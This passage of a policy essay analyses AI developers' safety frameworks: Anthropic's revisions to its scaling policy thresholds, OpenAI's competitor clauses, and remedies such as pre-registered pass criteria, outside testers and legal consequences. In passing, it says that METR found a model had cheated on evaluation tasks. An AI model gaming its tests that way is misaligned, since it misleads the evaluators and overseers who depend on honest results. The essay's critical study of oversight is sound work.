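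Some developers apply different safeguards to the same model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A company can therefore limit a capability where the risk is greatest without withholding it from everyone. But a regulator who sets the test and the threshold still hasn't decided how strict the safeguards will be for any particular user.

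### Rewriting the policy

A developer can also change what a threshold means or what happens when a model reaches it. Anthropic's policy has changed the most visibly, partly because the company publishes its old versions and a log of the changes.

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The May 2025 version still had a clear rule that Anthropic could deploy a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the thresholds or the company had implemented the required safeguards.

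On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that approach with its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for.

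The policy still contains commitments to delay, but they are conditional. In one scenario, Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or is about to develop one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one too. It will then delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, unless it comes to believe it no longer has a significant lead. In another, all competitors with such models have strong safety measures, and Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs.

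The definition of "highly capable" narrows these commitments further. In the current version, it means that a model has reached the AI research threshold, so even a very high score on a prescribed biology test could not trigger either commitment. A high score on a hacking test could not do so either, and none of the policy's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks, although Anthropic tests for them and applies safeguards. The company has made clear since April that it may pause in other circumstances and would strongly consider doing so, but it does not promise to.

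The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI itself assesses whether most of these conditions are met.

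Such clauses could lower standards step by step. If the strictest company has safeguards at level 10 and a rival releases a similar model at level 4, the first company could drop to 5 and still be more careful than its rival. A third company with the same clause could then drop from 8 to 6. Nobody has documented such a sequence, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the industry collectively weaken its standards.

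Anthropic has also changed how it words its thresholds. The February threshold for novel weapons concerned models that could "significantly help" actors such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. The weapons had to be capable of damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic raised the required ability, so that the model must be able to substitute for the scarce experts themselves, and lowered the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19.

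Anthropic's reasoning about Opus 5.5 follows the new wording. A model with serious weaknesses might significantly help a team that has a leading specialist even if it could not replace that specialist. The February wording would have required Anthropic to consider such help, but also whether the resulting weapon could do far more damage than COVID-19. The old wording might have led to the same verdict. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discloses the changes to both the novel weapons and the AI research thresholds.

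Companies have good reasons to revise these policies. Anthropic wrote in July that the AI research threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", and a company that finds a better definition should be able to adopt it. But some revisions in the log also made requirements less specific. In October 2024, Anthropic removed from its policy the prespecified evaluations, a requirement to spend 1% of computing power on elicitation, and a sixfold safety buffer. It explained that specific methods go out of date and that the science could not support a precise buffer. It also downgraded its threshold for models that can copy themselves and survive on their own to a "checkpoint", which prompted further tests instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

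Stelling and colleagues found that other companies had also weakened commitments, sometimes without a clear justification. They note that without a log and stated reasons, an outsider can't easily distinguish a sensible adaptation from a retreat. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. These fines may discourage a company from breaking its policy, but they could also encourage it to write one that is harder to break. The maximum fine is also small, since a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in about 18 hours.

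### Pass criteria stated in advance

A regulator could require each developer to register its pass criterion before testing, as drug researchers register their primary outcome. In the biology example, a developer that registered a threshold of 60% could not decide, after its model scored 70%, that the test was too easy.

Anthropic's experience shows why this is difficult. When it gave up prespecified evaluations, it argued that they could miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its most accurate tests changed too often for its board to approve them in advance. In 2024 it also replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks specified in its policy, although under one reading, the policy had to be updated first. The company believed the new tasks gave a stronger assessment, and it may well be right.

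A one-sided criterion would answer part of this objection. A developer would have to act on a score above the line, but would still have to consider other evidence if the score fell below it, because a low score would not prove the model safe. Developers could replace outdated tests, but only for models they had not yet started to test. Under such a rule, the 427-fold speedup would have counted as a crossing if Anthropic had made that task decisive. If the verdict on Opus 4.6 was correct, this would have been a false alarm, so the rule needs an appeal process. The rule also doesn't specify who sets the line, and a developer that expects a score of 70% could set it at 80%.

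### The highest credible result from any tester

A second remedy would have every developer act on the most alarming credible result, whoever produced it. This resembles the banks' output floor, except that any number of outside results could set the floor instead of one common formula. A developer's weak scaffold would no longer matter if UK AISI or METR had used a better one.

The word "credible" matters because a rule that took the highest of METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol would have credited the model with tasks it had cheated on. Someone has to check for such errors, and a developer would have a strong interest in finding one in any result it disliked.

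More testers also mean more false alarms. At the selection model's error rate, five independent testers would between them wrongly flag 58% of harmless models, compared with 29% for two. Developers would then have a reason to admit as few testers as possible, so the rule would need to give testers a right of access. A regulator could reduce the false alarms by requiring a second team to reproduce an alarming result within a few weeks. The stricter safeguards would apply in the meantime, but could be lifted if the second team did not reproduce the result.

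### A decision by someone else

Anthropic writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide whether developers' arguments for safety are adequate. But under its own policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision about the risk assessment and any release that follows. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company. The board and the Trust must both approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose.

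The policy also provides for outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports. They may not have a financial interest in the company, and the trust must approve their selection. They publish their disagreements but cannot block a decision. Their review is mandatory only if a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that an outside researcher would need, or if the trust asks for one. When Anthropic concluded that Opus 5.5 had not reached the AI research threshold, it also avoided one of the conditions for a mandatory review. This doesn't show that Anthropic reached its conclusion for that reason, but the requirement for an outside review should not depend on the conclusion being reviewed.

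Most companies have less internal oversight than this. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic described in detail something close to a dedicated executive risk officer, and that seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors.

A public authority with power to reject a developer's verdict would remove the most direct conflict of interest. It would still have to decide what counts as "significant" help, often with less knowledge of the model than the developer has. Politicians might press it to favor domestic companies, and officials might approve doubtful cases to avoid blame for a delay, or reject safe ones because they fear being blamed for a disaster. If the authority published its reasons, developers and critics could compare how it had treated similar scores. Over time, its decisions could give vague thresholds a more definite meaning.

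### Consequences fixed in law

A law could also specify what a developer must do once its model reaches a threshold, such as restrict access, monitor use and secure the model against theft. The developer could then no longer avoid these duties by rewriting its own policy or pointing to a less careful competitor. A law that covered every developer selling in a market would also weaken the argument that a developer that stops alone only helps its rivals, although developers outside the law's reach would remain a concern.

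Anthropic stopped writing detailed lists of controls for future models because it found them too rigid, and lists written into law would have the same problem. A list written for today's models might require a filter that attackers have since learned to bypass and omit one that works. A law could instead set an outcome, such as a limit on how often skilled attackers get past the safeguards in an independent test. But that test would also need an elicitation method and a pass criterion, and a developer could favor itself in those choices too.

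Fixed consequences also give developers more reason to avoid a threshold crossing, as in the displacement model. If a legislature made consequences severe but let developers interpret the scores, it could get fewer reported crossings from equally dangerous models. Consequences that increase in steps would reduce this effect. For example, a score near the threshold could lead to extra monitoring, and a score well above it could lead to restricted release. Developers would then gain less from interpreting a score a few points in their favor.
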